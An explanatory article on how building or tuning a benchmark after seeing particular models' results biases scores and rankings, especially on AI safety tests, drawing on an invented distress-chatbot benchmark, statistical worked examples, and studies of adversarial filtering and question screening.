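# How tuning a benchmark against the models it will judge biases safety evaluation

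## What does it mean to tune a benchmark against the models it will judge?

A safety benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing how often different AI models behave harmfully. Developers use the scores to track their own models, businesses use them to choose a model to build on, and regulators consult them when setting standards. Tuning a benchmark means changing its test items, simulated users, scoring criteria or code after seeing how particular models do on it. The people who build a benchmark usually do this before publishing it. If those models then appear in the published ranking, their scores partly reflect the changes. Models that nobody tried during development take the same test, although it wasn't changed in response to their results.

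### The parts of a safety evaluation

In an invented example, a small research group wants to know how chatbots answer a person in distress. It writes a benchmark of sixty units, called items. Each item is a conversation in which the user sends up to ten messages. Asking volunteers to act out despair several hundred times would be slow and unkind, so a language model, called a simulated user, plays the human. It works from a persona, a written description of the user's character, situation and aims. One persona is a 34-year-old warehouse worker who has been out of a job since spring and is sleeping badly. The worker wants company more than advice and will mention thoughts of suicide only if the chatbot seems to be listening. The chatbot that answers is called the model under test.

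When the conversation ends, a judge reads the transcript and scores it using a rubric, the written criteria for scoring a response. The judge can be a clinician, but is often another language model because there are hundreds of transcripts. Under the group's rubric, a conversation passes if the chatbot noticed the signs of risk, asked about them directly, pointed the user towards human help, and withheld information about methods of self-harm. The aggregate score is the share of the sixty conversations that pass, and the benchmark ranks the models by this score.

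Real benchmarks have most of these parts, in different proportions. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe a test from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds performance benchmarks. Its 43,090 items are written prompts that the builders produced from templates. Its three personas are a typical adult, an adult with malicious aims, and an adult at risk of suicide or self-harm who asks basic questions and doesn't know how to get round a model's safeguards.

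### The development loop

The group has access to three chatbots, A, B and C, and runs the first draft of its test on them. A passes 57 of the 60 conversations, B passes 58 and C passes 56. Because all three score near 95 per cent, the test barely separates the models, so the group reads transcripts.

The few failures mostly come from conversations in which the user hints at suicide without using the word. The group replaces 35 items that all three chatbots passed with 35 new ones full of hints. It also notices that B pastes the same helpline number into every first reply. That satisfies the rubric but reads as a brush-off, so the group rewrites the criterion to require that the chatbot point to help in a way that responds to what the user said. With C, the simulated user tends to say thank you and leave after two messages, so the group adds a line to the persona telling it to stay. Some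 of A's replies stop mid-sentence because the code caps their length, so the group raises the cap.

On the second run the scores spread out, with A passing 41, B passing 29 and C passing 36. In the same week a company releases chatbot D, and the group adds it for completeness. D passes 44 and goes to the top of the published table.

Nobody can tell from the table whether D really is the best of the four at talking to people in distress, or only looks best because the group spent a month looking for the weak spots of A, B and C and no time looking for D's. A, B and C are development models, meaning that the builders saw their results while they could still change the benchmark. D is a held-out model, meaning that its results played no part in the building. The builders didn't act in bad faith. A reviewer would probably have approved every change, and some of the changes made the test better.

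The MLCommons benchmark is a public example of part of this loop. Vidgen and colleagues ran version 0.5 on more than a dozen chat models to find the strengths and weaknesses of their approach, and planned to use the lessons in version 1.0. They hid the models' names and warned readers not to use version 0.5 to assess any system's safety, so the trial run produced no public ranking. Tuning would become a concern only if version 1.0 were used to test some of the same models and their earlier results had shaped it.

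### Where the results get back in

In the invented case, model results influenced the test at three points. One was the choice of items, where the group discarded items that every development model passed and wrote more like those that at least one failed. Keeping items because one or more development models failed them is called failure-based selection, and it is the most visible kind of tuning.

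The group also tuned the wording of personas and rubrics. The new criterion about helplines is reasonable and applies to every chatbot, but the group wrote it after seeing B's habit. Another chatbot may have an equally cold habit, such as telling every user to breathe slowly, and the rubric has no criterion for that because no transcript led the group to write one.

The surrounding code gets the least attention. It sends the messages, limits their length, handles empty replies, and turns the judge's verdicts into numbers. Small choices here can matter a good deal. Vidgen and colleagues wrote a formal test specification partly because benchmark results are sensitive to set-up details such as a prompt's phrasing, the worked examples before it, or an instruction to reason step by step. The group found the truncated replies because it was reading A's transcripts. If D formats its messages in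 an unusual way and the code discards the last paragraph, including the helpline, D fails those conversations without anyone knowing the cause.

Picking items that A failed tends to lower A's score, while debugging the code on A's transcripts tends to raise it. Either way, the result is a differential advantage, a gain or loss that affects some models and not others because of how the builders made the test.

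### Training on the test, leaks and ordinary piloting

Most public worry about benchmarks concerns the reverse process, in which the test stays fixed and the model changes. A developer can train a model on the benchmark's items, or adjust it until it does well on them. This can also happen by accident when published items end up in the web text that developers train on, which researchers call contamination. The model can then repeat good answers it has already seen while, as Vidgen and colleagues point out, its serious weaknesses remain.

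Tuning a benchmark doesn't require changing the model. Suppose the company behind A finished training it a year before the group wrote its first test item. The test can't have contaminated A's training data, but A is still a development model.

Training a model on a benchmark and tuning a benchmark against a model also call for different remedies. MLCommons requires model publishers not to train on the benchmark, and to withdraw their results if test data turns up in the training set. For later versions, it has considered keeping some prompts secret or delaying their release. These are sensible defences against training on the test, but they do much less about tuning, because a group can keep all sixty conversations secret and still have chosen them by watching A fail.

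Tuning is harder to distinguish from ordinary piloting. Every test needs a trial run to catch items that don't work, such as when the simulated user switches to the assistant's role or the judge returns a verdict that the code can't read. Repairing these faults is harmless as long as the group would make the same repair whichever model had exposed the fault, and looks for such faults in every model it ranks. But repairs can easily introduce bias. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write and review scientific papers, lists removing outliers as a way to bias a result if the researcher picks the removal rule afterwards and the rule affects the outcome. A group risks the same bias if it reads the verdicts before deciding which conversations were "invalid".

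Developers of tests for people often use pilot results to select items, not just to repair them. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* describes the making of an exam for selecting soldiers for cyber defence. For the knowledge part, specialists wrote about 100 items and tried them on security experts and on people similar to the eventual candidates. They measured each item's difficulty and how well it separated strong from weak performers, made adjustments, and kept 36. The pilot participants were stand-ins for future candidates, and such people are easy to find when the candidates are young recruits. Stand-ins are harder to find for leading chatbots, because there are few of them and the ones most worth piloting on are generally the ones that readers want to see ranked.

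### Older statements of the problem

Psychologists who design tests had met a version of this problem by 1950, when Edward Cureton published a short paper called "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney". It examined a common way of building a test to predict something, such as success in a job. A researcher writes many candidate items, gives them all to a group of people, keeps the items that best match how those people turned out, and then reports how well the finished test predicts the same people's outcomes. *Voodoo and circularity errors* (Vul and Pashler, 2012) summarises Cureton as showing that predictive power measured this way is worthless, the "baloney" of his title. Some items match the outcomes by luck, and the researcher keeps them because they match, then counts the same lucky matches as evidence that the test works.

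An argument about brain scans drew attention back to Cureton's paper. Gelman (2009), in *A longstanding principle in statistics*, quotes a letter in which Pashler says you only need to "swap voxels for items" to get the modern problem. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and a single scan can contain about 100,000 of them. Researchers would search them all for ones that responded in an interesting way, then use the same scan to report how strong the response was.

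In 2009 Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues named this practice "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* and showed how badly it can distort results. They took brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all of the data, they picked out the voxels that responded differently between conditions. They then split the data in half, trained a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. They got equivalent results when they ran the same procedure on random numbers, because the voxels had been chosen using both halves of the data.

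With properly chosen voxels, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, as did accuracy for the task in the real scans. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent but stayed statistically significant. The task finding was therefore an artefact, and the object finding was real but exaggerated.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 functional brain imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them, or 42 per cent. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were false, because some claims did not depend on the distorted figure and some distortions were probably small. Similarly, a reader who learns that builders tuned a benchmark knows that its ranking could be off, but not by how much.

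Vul and Pashler list cases of the same error in finance, epidemiology and genetics, including sets of genes that seemed to predict the course of a cancer but often did no better than chance on new patients. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* adds that researchers select their stimuli, task settings and outcome measures as well as their voxels, and that any of these choices can inflate an effect. A benchmark group is in a similar position when it chooses its items, personas and rubric.

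The parallel is imperfect because Cureton's inflated number described the test and did not harm the people who took it, whereas benchmark tuning distorts the scores of the models being tested. If it distorts only some models' scores, it can change which model ranks first. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend selecting with one set of data and measuring with another, and this remedy does carry over in principle. A benchmark builder can use a holdout of items, models, personas or judges that stay out of development until the final measurement.

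### Why safety tests are especially exposed

A group that builds a mathematics benchmark can also pick its problems by watching models fail, but it can't adjust the right answers, because the mathematics determines them. Many safety tests have no such answer key. Whether a reply to a frightened person was good enough is a judgement about values, and the builders write and revise the rubric that records that judgement.

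This leaves benchmark builders considerable freedom. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found only 36 that distinguish between levels of harm. Of those, 14 justify their levels by earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others rely on the builders' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason at all. They also found that 79 per cent of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of yes-or-no outcomes. With a pass mark, a small change of wording in the rubric can flip the verdict on a whole conversation, as the helpline criterion did for B.

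The other source of exposure is that serious failures can be rare. Suppose each chatbot mishandles one in every 500 ordinary conversations with a distressed user. For a service with millions of users, that would be an alarming rate. Yet each chatbot would have about an 89 per cent chance of getting through sixty such conversations without a failure, and there is a better than even chance that five such chatbots would all get perfect scores. Builders therefore look for prompts that are more likely to cause failures. Vidgen and colleagues observe that a model can in principle give a hazardous answer to any prompt, but is much more likely to do so when the prompt invites or touches on a hazard, and they wrote their prompts accordingly.

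Benchmark builders can choose a dangerous topic in advance without using a model, but to find the particular phrasing that produces a failure, they usually have to test prompts on whichever models they have available. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 33 are designed to find new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate. Their methods include red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and fuzzing, which automatically generates many variants of a prompt.

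Once the group has filled its test with hard cases this way, A's score of 41 passes out of 60 no longer estimates how often A fails real users. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of about ten in the risk they pose in use, once one accounts for how often each kind of request occurs. Readers can still hope to use such a test to compare models, but tuning can distort that comparison.

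## Why does looking at results bias the scores that follow?

Two equally safe models can score ten points apart on a test because its builders chose items that one of the models failed. The gap is much wider if the builders also report the run they used to choose the items, since some of the model's failures in that run were due to chance.

### Keeping what one model failed

Suppose a group has written 1,000 candidate items and wants to compare two new models, A and B. Each model fails 20 per cent of the items on average, so neither is safer. The group has access to A during development and will add B at the end.

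A model's answers vary from run to run, so each item has a failure probability rather than a fixed result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise splits an item's score into an average for that item and a random part that changes with every run. Suppose A has a failure probability of 0.8 on 100 of the candidates and about 0.133 on the other 900. B has the same distribution, but different items may be hard for B.

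The group runs A once and keeps every item that A fails. On average it keeps 80 of the hard items and 120 of the easier ones, so A's recorded failure rate on the resulting 200-item test is 100 per cent. When someone runs A on the finished test again, A fails about 64 of the 80 hard items and 16 of the 120 easier ones, or 40 per cent of the total.

The fall from 100 to 40 is regression to the mean, not an improvement in A. Results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. The easier items are in the test because A happened to fail them that day, and it passes most of them on the next run.

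But A's failure rate doesn't fall all the way back to 20 per cent, because hard items made up 10 per cent of the candidates and now make up 40 per cent of the test. A will keep failing those items on every rerun.

B's failure rate depends on how much its hard items overlap with A's. If A's hard items are unrelated to B's, B fails 20 per cent of the test, as it would any other set of candidates. If the same items are hard for both, B fails 40 per cent. If the models' failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, 50 of the 200 items are hard for B. It fails about 40 of those and 20 of the other 150, which makes 30 per cent. In that case, the final table would show A at 40 per cent and B at 30, or A at 100 and B at 30 if the group didn't rerun A.

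The general formula takes a few lines. Call A's failure probability on an item *p* and B's *q*. Over all the candidates, both have mean *m* and variance *v*, and the correlation between them is *r*. An item survives with probability *p*, so the kept items over-represent high values of *p* in exact proportion to *p*. The averages among the kept items are therefore:

- A on a fresh run: E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = (*m*² + *v*) / *m* = *m* + *v*/*m*
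- B: E[*pq*] / E[*p*] = (*m*² + *rv*) / *m* = *m* + *rv*/*m*

The gap between two equally safe models is (1 − *r*)*v*/*m*. In the example, *m* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.04, so *v*/*m* is 20 points. Since *r* is 0.5, the gap is half of that, or 10 points.

This assumes that the two models' failure probabilities have equal means and variances, and that runs are independent, so a chance failure on one run doesn't make failure more likely on the next run or for the other model. If B's failure probabilities are more spread out than A's, B has more of the extra failures than the formula predicts, and the gap narrows.

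### How big the gap is likely to be

If every item were equally hard, *v* would be zero, everything the group saw would be luck, and a rerun would put both models back at 20 per cent. At the other extreme, if a model always gives the same answer to the same item, its results don't depend on luck, and the gap is as large as it can be for a given *m* and *r*. A rerun still looks reassuring because it reproduces every failure.

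To get stable results, builders sometimes lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer on a true-or-false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the model fails half the items on average and *r* stays at 0.5, the gap given by the formula grows from about 8 points to 25.

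Real safety results depend a fair amount on both luck and the difficulty of the requests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests got different verdicts on different runs, though some of this variation came from the judge rather than the model. Most requests got the same verdict every time, so difficulty matters more than luck. But the requests that a model complied with more often also tended to get less consistent verdicts, and a group collecting failures will pick up those requests.

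There is less to go on for *r*. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models on tests with right answers and arrived at a rule of thumb. The variance of the difference between two models' scores on an item is about the same as the variance of one model's score alone. For models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their single-run scores. The *r* in the formula must be higher than this, because it compares the underlying probabilities, and luck dilutes the correlation between single runs. (In the worked example the single-run correlation would be only about 0.13, so A and B agree less than Wang's models do.)

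Wang's figures give an *r* of roughly 0.75 or more for MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They also imply a wider spread of difficulty than in the example, and these two differences roughly cancel out. At a 20 per cent failure rate, A would fail 60 per cent of the kept items on a fresh run and B at least 50 per cent, again a gap of up to ten points. Wang has no data on safety tests, which may behave differently.

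The gap also won't be the same for every held-out model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that two models more often give the same wrong answer if they share a company or architecture, or if both are accurate. Agreement on wrong answers doesn't quite measure whether the same items are hard for both models, but it suggests that selecting items that A fails lowers the scores of A's close relatives nearly as much as A's own, and those of unrelated models less. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that pattern for filtered test sets when the filtering model and the tested model share a base.

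*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, shows how luck can affect scores on a real test. Its builders tried to remove every question that existing models could answer, so those models should have scored close to zero if their answers never varied. They scored somewhat higher, which the builders attributed to randomness in the models' answers, including lucky guesses.

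Drawing new items removes the luck as reliably as a rerun does. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that the best models scored above their protocol's 80 per cent ceiling on a first set of mechanics problems. They then built a second set from harder kinds of problem and froze its items before running any model on them, so no item could be chosen because a model had happened to fail it. But if a group picks a *kind* of problem because A struggles with it, A will struggle with new examples of it too, so drawing new items doesn't remove that bias.

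### Choosing among versions

A group can also bias a score by drafting several versions of the whole test and keeping the one with the most interesting result. If a version has 100 items and a model fails 20 per cent of such items in the long run, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the long-run rate) is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 100, or 4 percentage points.

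Now suppose there are 20 versions, all equally good, each with its own items and its own run. Their scores will scatter around 20 per cent by chance. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the group that picks the version with the most failures will report about 27.5 per cent, a shift of 7.5 points. The shift grows more slowly as versions are added, averaging 2.3 points for two versions, 4.7 for five and 10 for a hundred. Using four times as many items in each version halves the standard error and therefore the shift.

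Rerunning the chosen version removes most of the 7.5 points. If item difficulty varies as in the earlier example, it accounts for a quarter of the variance, so about 1.9 points would remain. They would remain because the chosen version does contain items that are harder for that model.

A group may care more about the gap between two models than about either score. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference between two models is about as large as that of a single score. Choosing whichever of 20 versions puts A furthest behind B would therefore make A look about 7.5 points worse than B, even if the two were equally safe. *Third Eye* (2026), which is about self-improving AI systems, not benchmarks, checked for a similar effect when choosing among candidates. It found gaps of 0, 1.20 and 2.25 points between selection and later scoring, and it argues for keeping selection and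 scoring separate.

Those gaps are much smaller than 7.5 points, and real benchmark versions are also seldom independent. More often, the group collects one set of responses and scores it repeatedly, with a stricter rubric, then a looser one, then with a criterion removed. Good or bad luck in the responses affects all 20 versions' scores alike, so the group can select only on what differs between versions. When each pair of version scores has a correlation of *c*, the shift is multiplied by √(1 − *c*), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the 7.5 points to 2.4. The shared luck still affects the published score, but it doesn't come from choosing among versions.

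All of this assumes that the versions are equally good and differ only by chance, but scoring instructions can differ by much more. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for a judge, all with the same definition of harm, and had one language model apply them to the same responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Chance alone can't explain a spread of 24 points on 400 items. Some wordings made the judge stricter, and a group that picked the strictest would get much the same result on every rerun.

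The wording also affected some models far more than others. GPT-4.1's score varied by only 2.1 points across the 12 versions. The safest and least safe of the six models kept their places, but some in the middle changed order. Under one wording, 8.3 per cent of GLM-5's responses were harmful, compared with 4.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Under another, the figures were 15.0 per cent for GLM-5 and 16.8 per cent for Sonnet. Someone who sees these results before choosing between the two wordings is also choosing which model to call safer, even if they don't mean to.

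### Choices that nobody counts

Most groups make a series of small decisions rather than drafting 20 complete versions. Each decision has two or three defensible answers, so the possible combinations can soon exceed 20. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called such decisions "researcher degrees of freedom" and measured their effect on psychology experiments.

Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect by drawing all the data from the same distribution. By convention, a result is significant if it would occur at most 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect, so an honest analysis should give a false positive in one experiment out of 20. They then let an imaginary researcher make one ordinary choice after seeing the data, and counted how often at least one option gave a significant result across 15,000 simulated samples. The right-hand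 column below gives a comparable choice for someone building a benchmark.

| Choice left open | False positives | Comparable choice in a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% | Pass rate, mean rubric score, or a blend |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first look | 7.7% | Whether to write more items after a first run |
| Whether to adjust for gender | 11.7% | Whether to adjust for length of reply |
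| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% | Whether to drop one of three personas |

Combining these choices raises the false positive rate, even though each looks harmless by itself. The first two together give a rate of 14.4 per cent, the first three 30.9 and all four 60.7, so a researcher who makes all four is more likely than not to find an effect where none exists. Checking the results often also raises the rate. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after each addition and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group will get a false positive 22 per cent of the time.

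Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this by using these freedoms in a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth than those who heard the instrumental, a statistically significant difference.

The percentages don't transfer directly to benchmarks, whose builders usually want a good spread of scores and may never run a significance test. But benchmark builders also have to choose among several defensible rules. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 papers on reaction times and found "too fast to count" defined as the fastest 2.5 per cent of responses, or as anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong. A benchmark group deciding which conversations broke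 down badly enough to exclude has similar latitude, and can justify whichever rule it ends up with.

Scores can be biased even when a careful group tries only one rubric, makes one set of exclusions and reports the result. Gelman and Loken (2013) wrote *The garden of forking paths* largely to answer researchers who offer this as a defence. They distinguish fishing, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports the best, from running a single analysis that would have been different had the data come out differently. A researcher who does the latter may be entirely scrupulous, but the result is still biased because the data influenced the choice of the test that was then applied to them.

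One of Gelman and Loken's examples resembles benchmark building. Researchers used a questionnaire to study men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth, and the effect they were looking for wasn't significant among American respondents. They removed two questions that correlated poorly with the others, giving a sensible explanation about how the wording might sound to Americans, and the effect became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that the decision may have been perfectly reasonable, but it depended on the data. Rubin (2017), writing on the garden of forking paths, describes the general case, in which a researcher drops a questionnaire item because of how the items correlate in the current sample, but would have kept it with a different sample.

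The helpline criterion in the invented benchmark has this structure, since the group would have written a different one if the transcripts had shown a different habit. The group never compared alternatives, so it has no rejected drafts to disclose. Faulting people for what they would have done in other circumstances may seem unfair, and Gelman and Loken concede that the reasoning is somewhat paradoxical. They also say the problem matters less when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise. A model that fails five times as often as its rivals will probably look bad under any rubric the group might have written, but a gap of a few points could depend on which rubric the group chose.

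### Which way the bias points

Selecting items that a development model fails raises its failure rate by more than a held-out model's, unless exactly the same items are hard for both. Repairing whatever looks wrong in the development model's transcripts usually lowers its failure rate by more than the held-out model's. Suppose development model A and held-out model B each have a recorded failure rate of 20 per cent, and 5 of each model's 20 points come from faults in the test, such as truncated replies or verdicts that the code misread. The faults differ because the two models format their answers differently. A group that reads only A's transcripts and fixes every fault in them will publish 15 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B.

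Repairing a benchmark can change scores substantially. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a correction of *Humanity's Last Exam* that raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. These corrections came from expert review and cross-checks with models, not from reading one model's failures, and correcting a wrong official answer helps every model that had the right one.

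Repairs also tend to move scores toward what the group expected, because people look harder at results that surprise them. If the group trusts A, it will question A's failures but not its undeserved passes. In the helpline case, the repair lowered the chatbot's score instead, because the group doubted a pass and tightened the rubric.

Some changes to a benchmark raise one of a model's scores and lower another. In the first runs of Yang and Wang's engineering test, three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in 90. In all 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw but still marked the problem "solved", when the alternative was "cannot solve". A benchmark builder reading those replies could reasonably decide that the answer options were at fault. Yang and Wang later retested four models, all from one provider, with "flawed" as the alternative and a request to name and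 explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Yang and Wang reported both formats. A group that switched to the new format without saying so would have raised those models' scores for spotting flaws, with no way of knowing whether another company's models needed the same help.

Most development involves both selection and repair, so we can't tell whether A's score is too high or too low just from knowing that A was a development model. With the figures used here, selection would add ten points to A's failure rate relative to B's and repair would subtract five, but a group that spent its month debugging and hardly changed the items would leave A ahead. A single rule can even push two development models' scores in opposite directions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) gives the extreme case of a test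 made up only of items that one model solves and another fails, so the first model is bound to look better.

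## Does choosing items that certain models fail distort the ranking?

Choosing items this way distorted the ranking in the main controlled test, published in 2021. Models almost always dropped in the ranking if a related model had been used to help pick the items. Evidence from newer chatbots suggests the same effect but is more limited, and the one direct check on a safety test was too small to be conclusive.

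### Eighteen filters and four datasets

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen, Huang and Bowman tested whether a benchmark made harder using one model is equally hard for other models. They started from four existing sets of language questions. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense about everyday situations.

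To make the sets harder they used AFLite, an algorithm that removes the items a chosen model finds easy. Their version has four steps:

1. Train the chosen model, the filter, on a small part of the training data (a tenth of it for MNLI). Then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random part of the training items, and have every classifier answer every test item.
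3. Remove each test item that at least three-quarters of the classifiers get right.
4. Remove the most predictable training items too, and repeat from step 2 until few predictable ones remain.

The original AFLite filters a whole dataset before it is split into training and test items. Phang and colleagues changed it so that the classifiers never trained on test items. They ran the procedure with each of 18 models in turn as the filter, then rated all 18 on each of the resulting tests.

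They also trained the copies they rated separately from the copies they used as filters. A rated model therefore faced items that another copy had failed, rather than items it had failed itself. Any disadvantage must come from weaknesses the two copies share, not from chance effects of a single training run.

### Scores fell, and the order changed

Filtering lowered all scores, and filtering with a stronger model generally lowered them further. Most models score between 80 and 90 per cent on the full MNLI set. When the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, was the filter, none scored above 45 per cent, compared with about 33 for guessing. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

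The order of the 18 models depended on which of them was used to filter the items. Phang and colleagues point out that noise may be part of the reason. A strong filter leaves mostly items on which every model is close to guessing, so the scores bunch together. On MNLI, they fell between about 35 and 45 per cent. If such a test had 1,000 items, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, but neighbouring models would be only about 0.6 points apart on average, so they would often swap places by chance.

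But noise can't easily explain why models fell in the ranking when they had the same base as the filter. They fell in almost all of those cases, usually by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. None rose on any of the four datasets. Noise tends to pull down models that start at the top, but it should have lifted some of those in the middle.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two tests that people had written to defeat a model. For one of them, ANLI, which uses the same task as MNLI, writers saw at once whether the target model got their item wrong, and kept trying until it did. The target was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. In the later rounds, most of the models they tested scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because a model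 that guesses on every item still gets about a third of them right. RoBERTa-Large scored lower because the writers had looked for items that it answered wrongly.

AdversarialQA, a reading test with a separate set of questions for each of three target models, gave broadly similar results. Its questions were harder for every model, and those written against stronger targets were harder still. Only two of the target models in these collections were among the 18, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about how much human-written items lower their targets' scores.

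### A test on current chatbots

The models in the 2021 study are old, and most were built to classify text rather than write it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran a related experiment on chatbots, using 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for appeal court judges in Ukraine. A model can sometimes spot the right option without seeing the question, because the wrong options sound less like real law. Ovcharov tried to remove such items by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropping any item it got right at least five times. This left 8,128 items.

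The table gives the percentage of right answers for Haiku and three of the twelve other models in the main comparison.

| Model | Options only, dropped items | Options only, kept items | Full question, dropped items | Full question, kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 80.0 | 20.4 | 80.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.9 | 51.5 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0 | 32.0 | 90.5 | 74.0 |
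| Gemma 3 12B | 59.5 | 23.0 | 74.5 | 47.2 |

On the kept items, Haiku does worse than guessing when it isn't shown the question, just as RoBERTa-Large did on ANLI. GPT-5.6 still gets more than half of them right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Ovcharov added in November 2026, gets 49 per cent. Ovcharov found no sign that these models had memorised the exam, although it had been public since 2024. Gemini was no better at the items whose wording it could partly reproduce from memory than at the others.

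Haiku's choices were still useful, since eleven of the twelve other models also did far better than chance on the dropped items. But models that tended to pick the same options as Haiku lost more from the filtering. The correlation was 0.58 after Ovcharov excluded a model that answered "A" 92 per cent of the time. Of the remaining eleven models, GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku least and lost least.

The last two columns, where the models could see the question, are more reassuring. Haiku scored 23 points lower on the kept items than on the dropped ones, but three of the other twelve models had larger differences. Haiku ranked fourth of the 13 models on the dropped items and fifth on the kept ones, half a point behind the model above it. So selecting items on one weakness, guessing from the options, badly distorted the comparison on that weakness but hardly changed the ranking on the exam itself.

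*DRBENCHER* (2026) offers a smaller piece of evidence. It generates questions that require an AI agent to identify something, look up facts about it and do a calculation. One model, gpt-oss-120b, both wrote the questions and filtered them for difficulty. Of the questions that passed this filter, 78.8 per cent also passed a second filter using Llama 4 Maverick. The paper concludes that the choice of filter determines how hard the test is but not which answers are correct. That's reasonable, but about a fifth of the test still depended on which model did the filtering. Llama was the weaker filter, so one might have expected it to pass nearly all the questions.

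### Screening questions for difficulty

Some of the best-known benchmarks openly select questions that models fail, because the benchmarks would otherwise soon be too easy. When *Humanity's Last Exam* appeared, leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on popular academic tests. Its organisers tried each proposed question on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before a person reviewed it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

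The organisers present the resulting low scores as a sign of a large gap between models and human experts. But the screening models were bound to score low, so only results from models not used for screening can show that the questions are hard in general. Phang and colleagues also advise against measuring the difficulty of such a test with the model used to build it.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, had a looser screen. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until near the end of the work, when the older GPT-3.5 replaced one of them to make the questions slightly easier.

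Wei and colleagues recognised that this might have produced a test that was hard only for GPT-4o, so they also tested models from another company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 per cent correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o, and they concluded that the questions are probably hard for leading models in general. The check supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how much the screen lowered GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o might have led by more on unscreened questions.

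The disadvantage to GPT-4-type models matters because Claude and GPT-4o are close on other measures. Claude declined to answer 35 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4o only 1 per cent. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5 per cent right and GPT-4o 38.0 per cent. The screen selected questions for wrong answers and didn't count refusals, so it kept exactly the questions that lower GPT-4-type models' accuracy on attempted questions. Some of Claude's lead in that accuracy may come from the screen.

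### Filters also collect mistakes and disputes

A model can "fail" a question because the official answer is wrong. Suppose 2 per cent of candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a good model gets 90 per cent of the others right. A screen that keeps only the questions the model fails will keep nearly all the faulty ones and a tenth of the sound ones, so about 17 per cent of the finished test will be faulty.

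Choosing questions that models fail can also select questions whose official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible official answer. The reviewers had picked questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ elsewhere in the exam. SimpleQA also selected questions that models failed, yet Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of only about 3 per cent. They had a second person answer every question independently and dropped those where the two answers differed.

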